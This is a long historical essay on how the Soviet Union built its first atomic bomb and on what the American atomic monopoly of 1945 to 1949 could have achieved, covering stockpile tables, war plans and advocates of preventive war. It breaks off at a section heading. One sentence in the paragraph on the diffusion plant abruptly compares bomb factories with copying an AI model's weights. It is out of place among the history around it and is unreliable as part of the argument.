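Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor, F-1, in Moscow on 25 December 1946 to confirm the physics and make the first small samples of plutonium. It held about 46 tons of uranium and 420 tons of graphite. The specification for the graphite allowed five parts per million of boron, and the factory got the boron content below two. F-1 had no proper cooling and could run at high power only in bursts. Beria came to watch, was unimpressed, and wanted to know how he could be sure the reactor was running.

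Reactor A, the production reactor in the Urals, started on 19 June 1948 and reached its full power of 100 megawatts three days later. It required 150 tons of uranium and more than 1,000 tons of graphite. A chemical plant, which received its first batch on 22 December 1948, dissolved the irradiated uranium and extracted the plutonium. A third plant, which received its first batch in February 1949, turned the plutonium into metal. Hundreds of workers, half of them girls and young women, received very high doses of radiation.

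Reactor A broke down repeatedly, and Holloway says its problems closed it for a year. That figure looks plausible as a measure of lost output, though an unbroken year is hard to fit into the fourteen months between the reactor's start and the test. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so reactor A could have made about 100 grams a day, enough for a six-kilogram Nagasaki-type core in two months. According to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms at the end of 1949, or 190 days' output from a reactor that had been in service for more than 550 days. The shortfall is about a year's output, but the true loss was somewhat smaller because the test had used up one core and some plutonium was still in unprocessed fuel.

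In August 1949 the metal plant made the two plutonium hemispheres for the first bomb. On 29 August Kurchatov's team exploded it at Semipalatinsk, with an official yield of 22,000 tons of TNT. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Holloway doubts that the copy was exact, since an exact copy would have been more expensive. Beria, who still did not trust his scientists, drove to a physicist who had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946 and asked whether this explosion had looked the same.

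### Where the uranium came from

Soviet mines produced two tons of uranium in 1944 and seven in 1945. In May 1945 Kurchatov had seven tons of uranium oxide, about an eighth of what the F-1 reactor would need. In 1943 the Soviet Union had bought a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds from the United States. General Groves let the sale go through because a refusal might have revealed American interest in uranium, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

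The Soviets made up the shortage with uranium from Germany. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to look for uranium that the Germans had taken from Belgium. Counterintelligence officers interrogated a company manager, who named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about twenty Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in the tenth, in barrels in a leather tannery's warehouse. Another Soviet team found nearly 100 tons at the Auergesellschaft works in Oranienburg, which American aircraft had bombed. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total from Germany at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds.

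Chernyshev estimates that the German material could yield 150 to 200 tons of metal. F-1 and reactor A together needed just under 200 tons, so Oleynikov seems right that the seizures were about enough to start both. Kurchatov told Khariton how much time the German uranium had saved, but accounts of his remark differ. Holloway and Oleynikov report that he said a year. Chernyshev reports "several years", which is hard to believe because new mines were opening by 1946.

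The most important of these mines were in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between the Soviet zone of Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviets knew from the start about Jáchymov, on the Czechoslovak side, but did not expect much from it. They did not discover how large the deposits on the German side were until 1946. Soviet geologists also prospected across Central Asia, which had some known but undeveloped deposits, and in the early years they recruited mountaineers to help. By 1949 about 73% of the Soviet Union's accumulated uranium came from Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet total was still only a quarter of the American total, but the Soviet supply for that year was 86% of the American supply. The American belief that scarce ore would hold the Soviet project back was correct in 1945 but badly out of date by 1949.

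### The German specialists

The teams that went looking for uranium also brought back scientists. Holloway puts the number at about 200 and Chernyshev at 250, while Oleynikov counts almost 300 Germans at one institute, some of them recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. A few came willingly, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Others had little choice. Nikolaus Riehl of Auergesellschaft did not return home for ten years after two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms asked him to join them in Berlin for a few days.

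Of the German scientists, Riehl contributed most to the first bomb. At Elektrostal his group showed Soviet engineers how to make pure uranium metal on an industrial scale. After most of the Germans had gone home in 1955, the CIA judged that the group had probably sped up metal production by six to twelve months in 1946. The Soviet government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test, and Holloway believes he was the only German to receive this honour.

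The rest of the Germans' work came too late for the first bomb. Beria told the physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build the weapon. Ardenne feared that anyone who did so would never return to Germany, and he persuaded the committee to assign him isotope separation instead. His institute and Hertz's, both near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, then developed better barriers for gaseous diffusion. A CIA report in the National Security Archive ranks the barrier that Peter Thiessen's group designed second only to Riehl's uranium among the German contributions. Factories started making the new barriers in 1949, for the second generation of diffusion machines. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not depend on them.

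### Five spies and the evidence against them

The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet spying in the United States was only occasional until the two countries opened diplomatic relations in 1933. Soviet intelligence officers could then work from an embassy and consulates, and during the war they received material from at least five people inside the Manhattan Project.

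| Spy | Access | What he passed on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist. Isotope separation in Britain and New York, then implosion at Los Alamos from 1944 | Properties of plutonium, the implosion method, a sketch of the bomb with dimensions | Decrypted cables, his confession, Soviet files |
| Theodore Hall | Young physicist on implosion experiments at Los Alamos | An account of implosion and of the laboratory's work | Decrypted cables, a near-admission in the 1990s |
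| David Greenglass | Army machinist in a Los Alamos workshop | Rough sketches of moulds for the explosive lenses and of the bomb | Decrypted cables, his confession and court testimony |
| George Koval | Army technician in radiation safety at Oak Ridge, then at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium | Probably details of production, including polonium | Russian official statements since 2007 |
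| Oscar Seborer | Army engineer at Los Alamos who worked on the bomb's firing circuits | Unknown, possibly the firing circuits | An informant's reports in FBI files |

The case against Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass is strong. In a project called Venona, American code-breakers read parts of wartime cables between Moscow and its officers in the United States. The cables used cover names, but details of travel and family revealed who several agents were. Fuchs confessed to a British interrogator, and Greenglass confessed a few months later. Hall admitted nothing at the time. The American government could not prosecute him without revealing in court that it had broken the code, and the public learned of his role only when the government released the cables in the 1990s. Loeber (2002) has sections on these three but none on the other two.

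Fuchs was the most valuable source. Holloway singles out his report that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which was completely new to the Soviet scientists. This problem had forced Los Alamos to give up the plutonium gun. Greenglass was a machinist without scientific training, and his sketches added little to what a physicist working on implosion could explain. But they may have been useful as confirmation, because Beria suspected disinformation and would have found it hard to dismiss three men who described the same unusual device without knowing of one another.

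The contributions of Koval and Seborer are less certain. Koval was an American-born officer of Soviet military intelligence who returned to the Soviet Union in 1948. Russian officials have said that he supplied the recipe for the first Soviet initiator, the small part at the centre of the bomb that contains polonium and releases neutrons at the right instant. The evidence is a medal and a few official statements. By Chernyshev's count, Russia has made four undercover agents Heroes for atomic spying, largely because of research by a military intelligence colonel. An intelligence service has reasons to promote its successes, and no decrypted cable or confession confirms what Koval delivered.

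Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified Seborer in 2019. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), another member of his spy ring had told an informant, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". This claim is second-hand, and "formula" is vague. Klehr and Haynes were then still waiting for the government to declassify files on his work. Newser's *Newly Uncovered Atomic Spy May Have Been Key for Soviets* (2020) reports on later releases suggesting that he passed on important advances, and it argues that the other three spies had not supplied enough to explain how quickly the Soviets succeeded. That argument assumes that another spy is needed to explain the speed, but a workforce of hundreds of thousands, German uranium and a design from Fuchs already explain much of it.

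In his memoirs, the former secret police general Pavel Sudoplatov claimed that Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi and Niels Bohr had also supplied secrets. The claim caused a sensation, but Soviet files have not confirmed it.

### What the Americans published

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved the most important fact about the bomb, that it worked, so the Soviets did not need spies to learn it. Until then, a sceptic in Moscow could believe that the whole enterprise was a dead end or a deception. The news justified building everything at once and persisting when plants failed, though it did not make any particular step easier.

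A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government also published an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the work on reactors, plutonium and the separation of uranium isotopes, and showed which approaches had succeeded, but it left out implosion. In 1946 a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation and sold them at five rubles each.

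Smyth's book was useful because thousands of engineers who would never see the stolen papers could read it and discuss it openly. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that he was reading American secrets, so he proposed promising lines of research or raised ideas in seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves. It is impossible to say how much time the book saved, since the spies had already reported much of what it contained.

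### Which steps the spies shortened

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved fall between one and three years. Carnegie Quarterly, drawing on Holloway's book, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of sixteen months to a little over three years. Burr estimates a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists cites "some estimates" of about two years. Holloway thinks the Soviets would have managed alone mainly because their physicists had come so far by 1941. They could use the stolen information well because they already understood the subject, and they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently.

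Espionage probably saved Soviet physicists months. Soviet theorists had calculated a critical mass for themselves. They lacked measurements, especially of plutonium, but could have made them once the F-1 reactor was producing samples in 1947.

The spies saved far more time on the design. Without Fuchs and Hall, Khariton's team might have planned a plutonium gun, discovered in 1947 that spontaneous fission made it unworkable, and then had to invent implosion. Los Alamos, with many of the best physicists in the world, needed about a year to get from that discovery to the Trinity test. KB-11 had 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians in 1947. Even with a sketch of the finished bomb, its staff set off more than 100 tons of explosives in experiments before they had a device they trusted.

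The Soviet Union had one alternative to implosion, the uranium gun. Holloway says that this would have been the first Soviet bomb if enriched uranium had been available sooner. The diffusion plant did not produce useful amounts of weapon-grade uranium until 1950 or 1951. Even if the Soviet Union had known nothing about implosion, it could therefore have tested the simpler weapon at around that time, which supports Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952. The support is imperfect because spying had also helped Soviet work on diffusion.

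Stolen reports mainly helped the Soviets choose how to produce material for the bomb. Kurchatov learned from them that a graphite reactor worked and that plutonium was worth pursuing. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium, and Riehl's group did more than any spy to turn it into metal.

Espionage helped Soviet industry least. Oleynikov writes that Soviet intelligence had obtained very detailed information on the American plant at Oak Ridge, including blueprints. The Soviets started their own diffusion plant in 1948, with 6,200 machines, but it had no finished product until November 1949, after the first test. Bearings in the compressors failed because their makers had left no room for the metal to expand when hot. Uranium gas reacted with traces of moisture and settled inside the machines as powder. Engineers and visiting Germans spent months on these faults. A bomb design is useless without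 such factories, but anyone who copies an AI model's weights can run it on computers that are already for sale.

### Whether theft or plutonium set the pace

The first Soviet bomb was a copy, and its most difficult part came from Los Alamos, which supports the view that spying was decisive. Chernyshev accepts that intelligence was paramount up to 1945 but thinks that Soviet effort mattered most afterwards. He adds that even an earlier decision to build the bomb would hardly have produced it sooner, because the country had no uranium. He is writing in praise of his own institution, so his judgement of its merits needs some caution, but the dates support him on the materials. By 1949 the designers were waiting for plutonium. Khariton's team exploded the bomb in the same month that the metal plant made the hemispheres. In March 1949 the government had ordered KB-11 to prepare to assemble 20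 bombs a year, but the plutonium in hand at the end of the year was enough for only three.

Knowing how to build a bomb is not enough to produce one quickly. The Soviets took as long as the Americans to get from first reactor to first test, although the Americans had no one to copy. Britain was slower still, even though its scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing most of what Fuchs had given the Soviets. Chernyshev quotes the British government scientist Henry Tizard as saying, "We knew everything in 1945, but we completed it in 1952." Britain also spent less and was in less of a hurry, so its slower pace cannot be attributed to factories alone.

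The two views conflict less than they seem to. A bomb is ready only when its slowest part is ready. In 1949 that part was the plutonium, partly because espionage had sped up the design. Without that help, Khariton's team might still have been working on the design when the plutonium was ready. Espionage saved roughly the time the plutonium would have sat unused until an unaided design was finished, plus any time that false starts in choosing and building reactors would have added to plutonium production. For the same reason, the savings cannot simply be added together. A year for the German uranium, six to twelve months for Riehl and one to two years for the spies total two and a half to four years, but several of these gains overlapped. One to two years seems the most defensible estimate for the spies alone, though three is possible if Khariton would have found implosion very hard.

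Soviet files are unlikely to narrow this range much, since they record what happened and the question is what would have happened otherwise. They are also a poor guide to which ideas were stolen, because Kurchatov shared the intelligence with only a few others. Many scientists assumed that a second, secret Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition, and his colleagues learned only in the last years of the Soviet Union, or after its collapse, how often his ideas had come from intelligence reports.

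## Stockpile figures and war plans: what the monopoly could have done in a war

The American stockpile was small while Kurchatov's team was working towards a first Soviet bomb. In June 1947, almost two years into the monopoly, the United States had 13 atomic bombs. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The government had already released the totals up to 1948 but kept the later ones secret for more than forty years.

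| Year | Bombs in stock | Built in the year | Retired in the year | Total yield, tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 180,000 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 260,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1,250,000 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4,190,000 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9,530,000 |

These figures are counts at 30 June, when the government's financial year ended. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) labels the series by financial year, and *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, dates the counts of 9 and 13 to the end of June. The 1945 figure must be a later count, because nobody had finished a bomb by that June.

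Many publications print higher figures for the same six years: 6, 11, 32, 110, 235 and 369. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by an American environmental group, lists them as end-of-year totals, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* repeats them. Each is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up to a whole bomb. For 1948, the average of 50 and 170 is 110. Somebody almost certainly estimated the December totals by drawing straight lines between the June ones, so the higher series is not independent evidence and the official June figures are the ones to use.

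### Why a bomb in stock was not ready to drop

The official totals count bombs for which the government had the parts. On 3 April 1947 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took a short report to Truman. The commission was the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme from the Army that January. According to *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the report had a blank where the number of bombs should have been, and Lilienthal supplied the number aloud. It was very small, and Truman was visibly shocked. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the Army had not finished training its own.

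Historians have since put the number at about seven, fewer than the official count of nine from the previous June, probably because the two counts included different things. Lilienthal counted only bombs with every necessary part, and he told Truman that stocks of some critical parts were dangerously low. The reactors at Hanford were also in poor condition, and the process for extracting plutonium there discarded large amounts of uranium.

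Assembly was slow because the wartime scientists had designed the Nagasaki-type bomb, called Fat Man, for use within days. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, later said, "we had lousy bombs." Abrahamson, in an article on the Army officers who took over the work, describes a device with hundreds of parts that had taken a team of scientific experts a week to assemble. Its batteries took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days, and the team had to remove the bomb's armoured case to reach them. The plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the surrounding explosives within hours, so the team had to insert it last, through a trap door. The polonium in the initiator loses half its strength in about four months, so the United States needed a steady supply of fresh polonium from Hanford to keep bombs ready.

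In August 1946 the Army began training about sixty young engineer officers, none of whom knew anything about atomic energy, to assemble atomic bombs at Sandia Base in New Mexico. They divided the work among nuclear, electrical and mechanical teams working at the same time, and cut assembly from days to hours. In November 1947 they took the parts of six bombs and a portable building by a long, roundabout route to an airfield in Utah and assembled the bombs there. B-29s flew the bombs on practice missions and dropped one, without its core, on a test range in California. This exercise, 28 months into the monopoly, was the first time the armed forces had shown that they could prepare atomic bombs at a makeshift base.

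People trained to assemble bombs remained scarce. In the spring of 1948 the Commission was about to send its assembly teams to the Pacific for tests. Hewlett and Duncan report that Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, feared that a surprise attack on the ships there might leave the country with nobody to assemble its bombs. Officials briefly discussed postponing the tests.

The Air Force was also short of suitable aircraft. A standard B-29 could carry an atomic bomb only after mechanics had rebuilt its bomb bay. The Air Force had 46 rebuilt aircraft at the end of the war and only 23 in working order at the end of 1946. A B-29 could attack a target about 2,000 miles away and return, so it could reach the important Soviet cities only from Europe or Asia, where the Air Force stationed some B-29s in 1948. The B-36, with a radius of 5,000 miles, could attack from Alaska. The first ones arrived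 in 1948, but the bomber was not in full service until 1951.

Money was part of the reason. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), a study of the early Strategic Air Command, reports that the government planned to cut military spending from $49 billion in 1946 to $15 billion the following year. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than halfway through the monopoly, and tight budgets then held the force back. The crews were also poorly prepared. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his bombers on a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his own account no crew completed the mission as planned.

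### What the Air Force asked for in 1945

Within five weeks of Nagasaki, the air staff had calculated how many atomic bombs it wanted. Its study, which survives in the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945), assumed a war with the Soviet Union some time before 1955. The staff listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance and picked 15 as first priorities. It thought three well-placed bombs would throw any modern city into chaos. It estimated that ten of the priority cities needed three bombs each, four needed two and one needed a single bomb, for a total of 39 bombs.

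They added ten bombs for air bases that an enemy might set up in the Western Hemisphere and ten for cutting off battlefields, for instance by closing the Dardanelles or the Suez Canal, which brought the total to 59 bombs on target. They estimated that defenders would stop 35% of the attacking force and that three quarters of the remaining bombs would fall close enough to their targets, so about 48% of the bombs sent would be effective. Dividing 59 by 0.48 gave a minimum stock of 123 bombs. The same calculation for all 66 cities gave an ideal stock of 466.

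The United States then had at most two bombs and, as the officers noted, no approved programme for making more. If the stock grew steadily between the official counts, it passed 123 early in 1949 and 466 in the summer of 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

Groves called the request excessive. He did not object to the plan itself but thought the officers had underrated the bomb. They had assumed that one bomb would destroy four square miles, and he told them to assume at least twice that area. He added that an attacker could put a city out of action without destroying all of it. He gave no number of his own. If one bomb on target were enough for each city, the officers' method would give a minimum of 73 bombs and an ideal stock of 179. The United States would have reached the minimum in about September 1948 and the ideal stock just before Joe-1. The requirement therefore depended heavily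 on how much destruction counted as enough, and the only evidence at that date came from two Japanese cities.

The officers also knew little about their targets, and warned that reliable information on Soviet industry, population and transport was extremely scarce. The last Soviet census dated from 1939, and for some cities the only figures for built-up area were from 1927. They could not tell how many of the people evacuated from Soviet cities during the war had returned.

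### How the stockpile began to grow

From June 1946 to June 1949 the stock rose from 9 bombs to 170, doubling every eight and a half months on average. At the first year's rate, it would have taken 23 months to double. Over the next two years it doubled every six or seven months, and in the year after June 1949 the doubling time lengthened to 15 months.

Much of the credit for the stockpile's growth usually goes to Operation Sandstone, three test explosions at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific in April and May 1948. In the wartime plutonium bomb, the heavy uranium shell lay directly against the core. The designers now left a gap so that the shell was already moving fast when it struck the core, as a swung hammer drives a nail better than one resting on it. Norris and colleagues report that this "levitated" core gave 75% more yield from the same amount of fissile material. Los Alamos also tested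 composite cores, which combined plutonium with uranium-235. During the war, uranium-235 could be used only in the wasteful gun design. Composite cores made better use of the supply, because Oak Ridge was producing uranium-235 reliably while the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium, were having problems.

Sandstone cannot explain the first jump, however, because the stock had almost quadrupled by the end of June 1948, only weeks after the tests. That growth came mostly from solving more routine production problems. Manufacturers had finally produced acceptable explosive castings for the bomb in April 1947, and composite cores had begun to enter the stockpile by the end of that year, before anyone had tested one. Hanford had shut down one of its three reactors in March 1946 to preserve it, and restarted it in July 1948. The first of the new reactors there did not start until October 1949,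 too late to add to the stock during the monopoly.

From March 1949, the improved cores went into the Mark IV, the first bomb made on an assembly line. The Nuclear Weapon Archive counts 120 of the older Mark III, a production version of Fat Man, built between April 1947 and April 1949, and 550 Mark IVs built by May 1951. On those numbers, about two thirds of the American bombs at the time of Joe-1 were still Mark IIIs, which took a long time to assemble and had unreliable batteries. The Air Force retired all of them by the end of 1950, so the stock rose by only 129 that year, although the factories made 264 bombs.

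### The war plans, from Pincher to Trojan

In 1946, American officers drew up Pincher, their first plan for a general war with the Soviet Union. They assumed that the Soviet army would overrun most of Western Europe, American troops would withdraw, and bombers would then attack Soviet industry from places such as Britain and the Middle East. Few of the planners knew how many atomic bombs existed.

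Later plans specified numbers of bombs and target cities, which historians have recovered from declassified files. Planners assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities in Broiler, drafted in late 1947; 50 bombs to 20 cities in the air plan for Halfmoon, in the spring of 1948; and 133 bombs to 70 cities in Trojan, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted around the start of 1949. Each total is close to the number of bombs the United States had at the time or would have within a few months, so the planners were apparently asking what they could do with the bombs available. When military officials instead estimated how many they needed to defeat the Soviet Union, they arrived at about 400, according to Abrahamson.

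Secrecy made the planning worse. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which estimated how far Soviet forces could advance in a war in 1949, reported that nobody had told it when, on what scale or how effectively the Allies might use atomic weapons. It therefore had to leave the American atomic offensive out of its forecast.

### The Harmon committee's estimate

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked what the planned atomic attack would achieve. The Joint Chiefs gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. They reported on 12 May 1949, three and a half months before Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic test. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined the first phase of the war plan Trojan, an attack on 70 cities over about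 30 days.

The declassified text leaves out the number of bombs, but its damage estimates fit the historians' figure of 133. The committee expected at least light blast damage over 650 square miles. That is 4.9 square miles for each of 133 bombs, slightly more than the Air Force had assumed in 1945.

The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the 70 cities. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40%. The committee thought that the bombs themselves would put 20 to 30% of industry out of use until major rebuilding, and it raised the figure to allow for casualties, confusion and broken supply links. Oil was the weakest point, and the committee expected severe damage to 60 to 75% of refining and 70 to 95% of the capacity to make high-grade aviation fuel. It put the loss of raw steel at 35 to 50%, but thought that this would affect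 the war only slowly. Damage to electricity generation would be negligible, and unskilled labourers could soon repair the railway lines.

The committee expected that the attack would not by itself "bring about capitulation, destroy the roots of Communism or critically weaken" the leadership's hold on the people. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. It would also create a psychological crisis, but the Allies could exploit this only if they followed up quickly with armed force and propaganda. The committee still wanted the bomb used early because nothing else could do serious damage so fast.

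These estimates were generous to the bombers because the committee's instructions were to assume that every bomb reached its target. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. If only half the bombs were delivered, close to the Air Force's 48% of 1945, they expected about 1.5 million deaths and at least light damage to 13% of the Soviet urban area, compared with 26% if every bomb arrived. They had planned to assess damage plant by plant but lacked information on Soviet factories, so they used the proportion of urban land destroyed to estimate damage to industry as a whole.

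The opinions about morale were even less certain. The Joint Chiefs accepted the report in general but called these conclusions informed opinions on an "abstruse and controversial matter". The services were then competing fiercely for money and for a share in atomic warfare, and the Navy had an interest in doubting what Air Force bombers could achieve. But the committee's senior member was an Air Force general, and the committee could draw on American postwar studies, which had found that Germany kept up and even increased its arms production under bombing until 1944, when the attacks became overwhelming and Allied armies were advancing.

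### The Soviet army's hold over Western Europe

Although the Soviet Union could not destroy American cities, it could occupy the capitals of America's friends. American planners thought that its army could reach the Rhine within a day and soon hold all of Europe except Britain and Scandinavia. A one-day advance is hard to believe unless nobody resisted. The Joint Intelligence Committee's forecast for 1949 was that the main advances would take about 90 days and would include Scandinavia and most of the Middle East. Western estimates of Soviet strength were probably too high, because the Soviet Union had sent millions of soldiers home after the war too. But American forces had shrunk so far that even a smaller Soviet army would have been hard to stop.

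Atomic bombing would have come too late to prevent a Soviet advance. Harmon's committee judged that the attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to move quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Soviet stocks of weapons, food and ammunition would last through the first campaigns, and fuel was short but not critically. By the time shortages slowed the army, it might already hold the Channel coast and threaten the British airfields the B-29s were to use. The United States would then have had to bomb the cities of occupied allies or land armies in Europe again. The Soviet Union therefore had a deterrent in its army before it had an atomic bomb.

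### American superiority after August 1949

The first Soviet nuclear test, Joe-1, ended the monopoly while the American stockpile was still growing fast. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists estimates of the Soviet stockpile that can be compared with the official American figures. The American figures are for June. If the Soviet estimates are for December, as is usual in such tables, the comparison slightly understates the American advantage.

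| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimate) | American surplus | American bombs per Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 169 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 294 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 413 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 791 | 17 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 1,049 | 10 |

The American surplus over the Soviet stockpile grew about sixfold in four years, while the ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell from 170 to 10. The estimates of Soviet bombs may be too high for the early years, since Burr found only a handful of deliverable Soviet weapons at the end of 1951. American bombs also became more powerful, and their combined yield rose from 4.2 million tons of TNT in 1949 to 72.8 million in 1953. With more bombs, higher yields and better means of delivery, the United States was much better able to devastate the Soviet Union in 1953 than at any time during its monopoly. The falling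 ratio also mattered, because even 25 Soviet bombs could have done terrible damage to Britain and France.

### Could the United States have won?

There is a very strong case that the atomic monopoly could not have decided a war before the middle of 1948. The United States had 13 bombs in June 1947. If 48% of them had been effective, that would have meant six bombs, enough to put two large cities out of action at the Air Force's rate of three per city. There were hardly enough teams and aircraft to deliver even those six.

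By the summer of 1949 the answer is much less clear. At the same rate, 82 of the 170 bombs would have been effective, more than the 59 that the Air Force had considered the minimum in 1945. An advocate of the bomb could fairly say that the Harmon committee found the initial attack insufficient but assessed only the first 30 days, and the war would have gone on after that. American factories made another 264 bombs in the following year, and the Soviet Union had no good way to attack the factories. Repeated attacks on refineries might have grounded the Soviet air force and immobilised much of the army.

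However, the 2.7 million deaths that the committee expected were a tenth of what the Soviet Union had lost between 1941 and 1945, and its government had not surrendered even when German troops were near Moscow. Losses on that scale within a month might have had a different effect. The first attack would probably also have gone worse than the committee assumed, given how poorly LeMay's crews had done in their practice attack on Dayton.

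By 1949 the United States could probably have won a long war against the Soviet Union by using atomic bombs together with armies and its much larger economy, though Soviet forces would have occupied Western Europe. It could not have counted on winning with bombs alone. Officials had thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take 400 bombs, and the stockpile did not reach that number until about the spring of 1951, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs to retaliate with. If the officials' figure was right, the United States never had enough bombs during its monopoly. For most of that period it had no decisive strategic advantage, and it is doubtful that it had one at the end.

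A more limited aim would have been to destroy the Soviet bomb project before it succeeded. The planners had set aside some bombs for Soviet atomic plants, but Harmon's committee found in May 1949 that nobody had enough confirmed information to assign any of those bombs to a target. The committee also had no evidence that the attack on the 70 cities would happen to destroy a significant part of the project. By then, the plutonium reactor in the Urals had been operating for almost eleven months.

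## The case for preventive war and why Washington rejected it

Several well-known people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ran out. Some wanted to threaten the Soviet Union until it accepted inspection or some other demand, which might have worked without a war. Others wanted to attack without waiting for a provocation. Before Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic test, an attack might have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Afterward, an attack would have had to destroy finished bombs as well as factories, and the Soviets could have used any surviving bombs against Western Europe.

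### What the advocates proposed

| Advocate | Date | Proposal | Threat or attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | January 1946 | Destroy the atomic plants of any country that is not a firm ally | Attack, once a country starts building | His own memorandum |
| Bertrand Russell | 1945–48 | Make the Soviet Union join an international authority that alone holds the bomb | Threat, with war if it failed | His articles and a later interview |
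| Winston Churchill | 1947–48 | Force the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany, or bomb the Kremlin | Threat in one report, attack in another | Second-hand accounts |
| John von Neumann | 1950 | Bomb the Soviet Union at once | Attack | A remark printed after his death |
| Francis Matthews, Navy Secretary | August 1950 | Be willing to start a war for the sake of peace | Unclear | A public speech |
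| General Orvil Anderson | A few days later | Bomb the Soviet atomic sites | Attack, if ordered | A newspaper interview |

Groves's memorandum opens the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of papers from 1946. He wrote that the United States would follow this policy if it were ruthlessly realistic, which suggests that he did not expect it to. He named no country, and the attack would come only after a country had begun to build atomic weapons. A few weeks earlier he had told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, so by his own forecast there was no target to attack yet.

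Russell, the British philosopher, argued that the United States should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority even at the risk of war. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, stresses that Russell's main aim was to make a general nuclear war impossible, and that he cared less about making Russia democratic. Russell thought a one-sided atomic war soon would be a lesser evil than a two-sided one later. He wanted the United States as the enforcer because it was less imperialistic than other powers, but he saw that the same scruples made Americans unwilling even to consider destroying Soviet cities. A Soviet leader who knew this had little reason to give in. When newspapers reported in November 1948 that Russell had called for war, he protested that he had only called for a threat. In a BBC interview in 1959, he conceded that nobody should make such a threat without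 being ready to carry it out, and said he would have been ready.

Churchill, then leader of the opposition, was much blunter in private than in public. According to an FBI memorandum, he suggested bombing the Kremlin in a conversation with a Republican senator in 1947. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, reported that Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities destroyed. In a speech that October, Churchill only urged the West to press for a settlement while it alone had the bomb.

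The other three proposals date from 1950, after Joe-1, and the two public ones came during the first summer of the Korean War. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on implosion, reportedly said that if people proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. *Life* magazine printed the remark in 1957, after his death. Matthews told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. Anderson, who ran the Air Force's war college, told a reporter that if ordered to, he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". His claim is hard to believe, because fifteen months earlier the Harmon committee had found too little information to assign even one bomb to such a target. General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed Anderson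 from his post.

*Nuclear monopoly* (Quester, 2000), a study of why the United States did not strike before 1949, also names the physicist Leo Szilard and the Air Force generals Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad as advocates of preventive war. Blackwell notes that Quester overlooks James Burnham, whose book *The Struggle for the World* came out in 1947. Even with Burnham, the list of public advocates is short. He and Russell are the clearest examples of people who argued for preventive war in print while it could still have preserved the monopoly.

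### How military planners treated the idea

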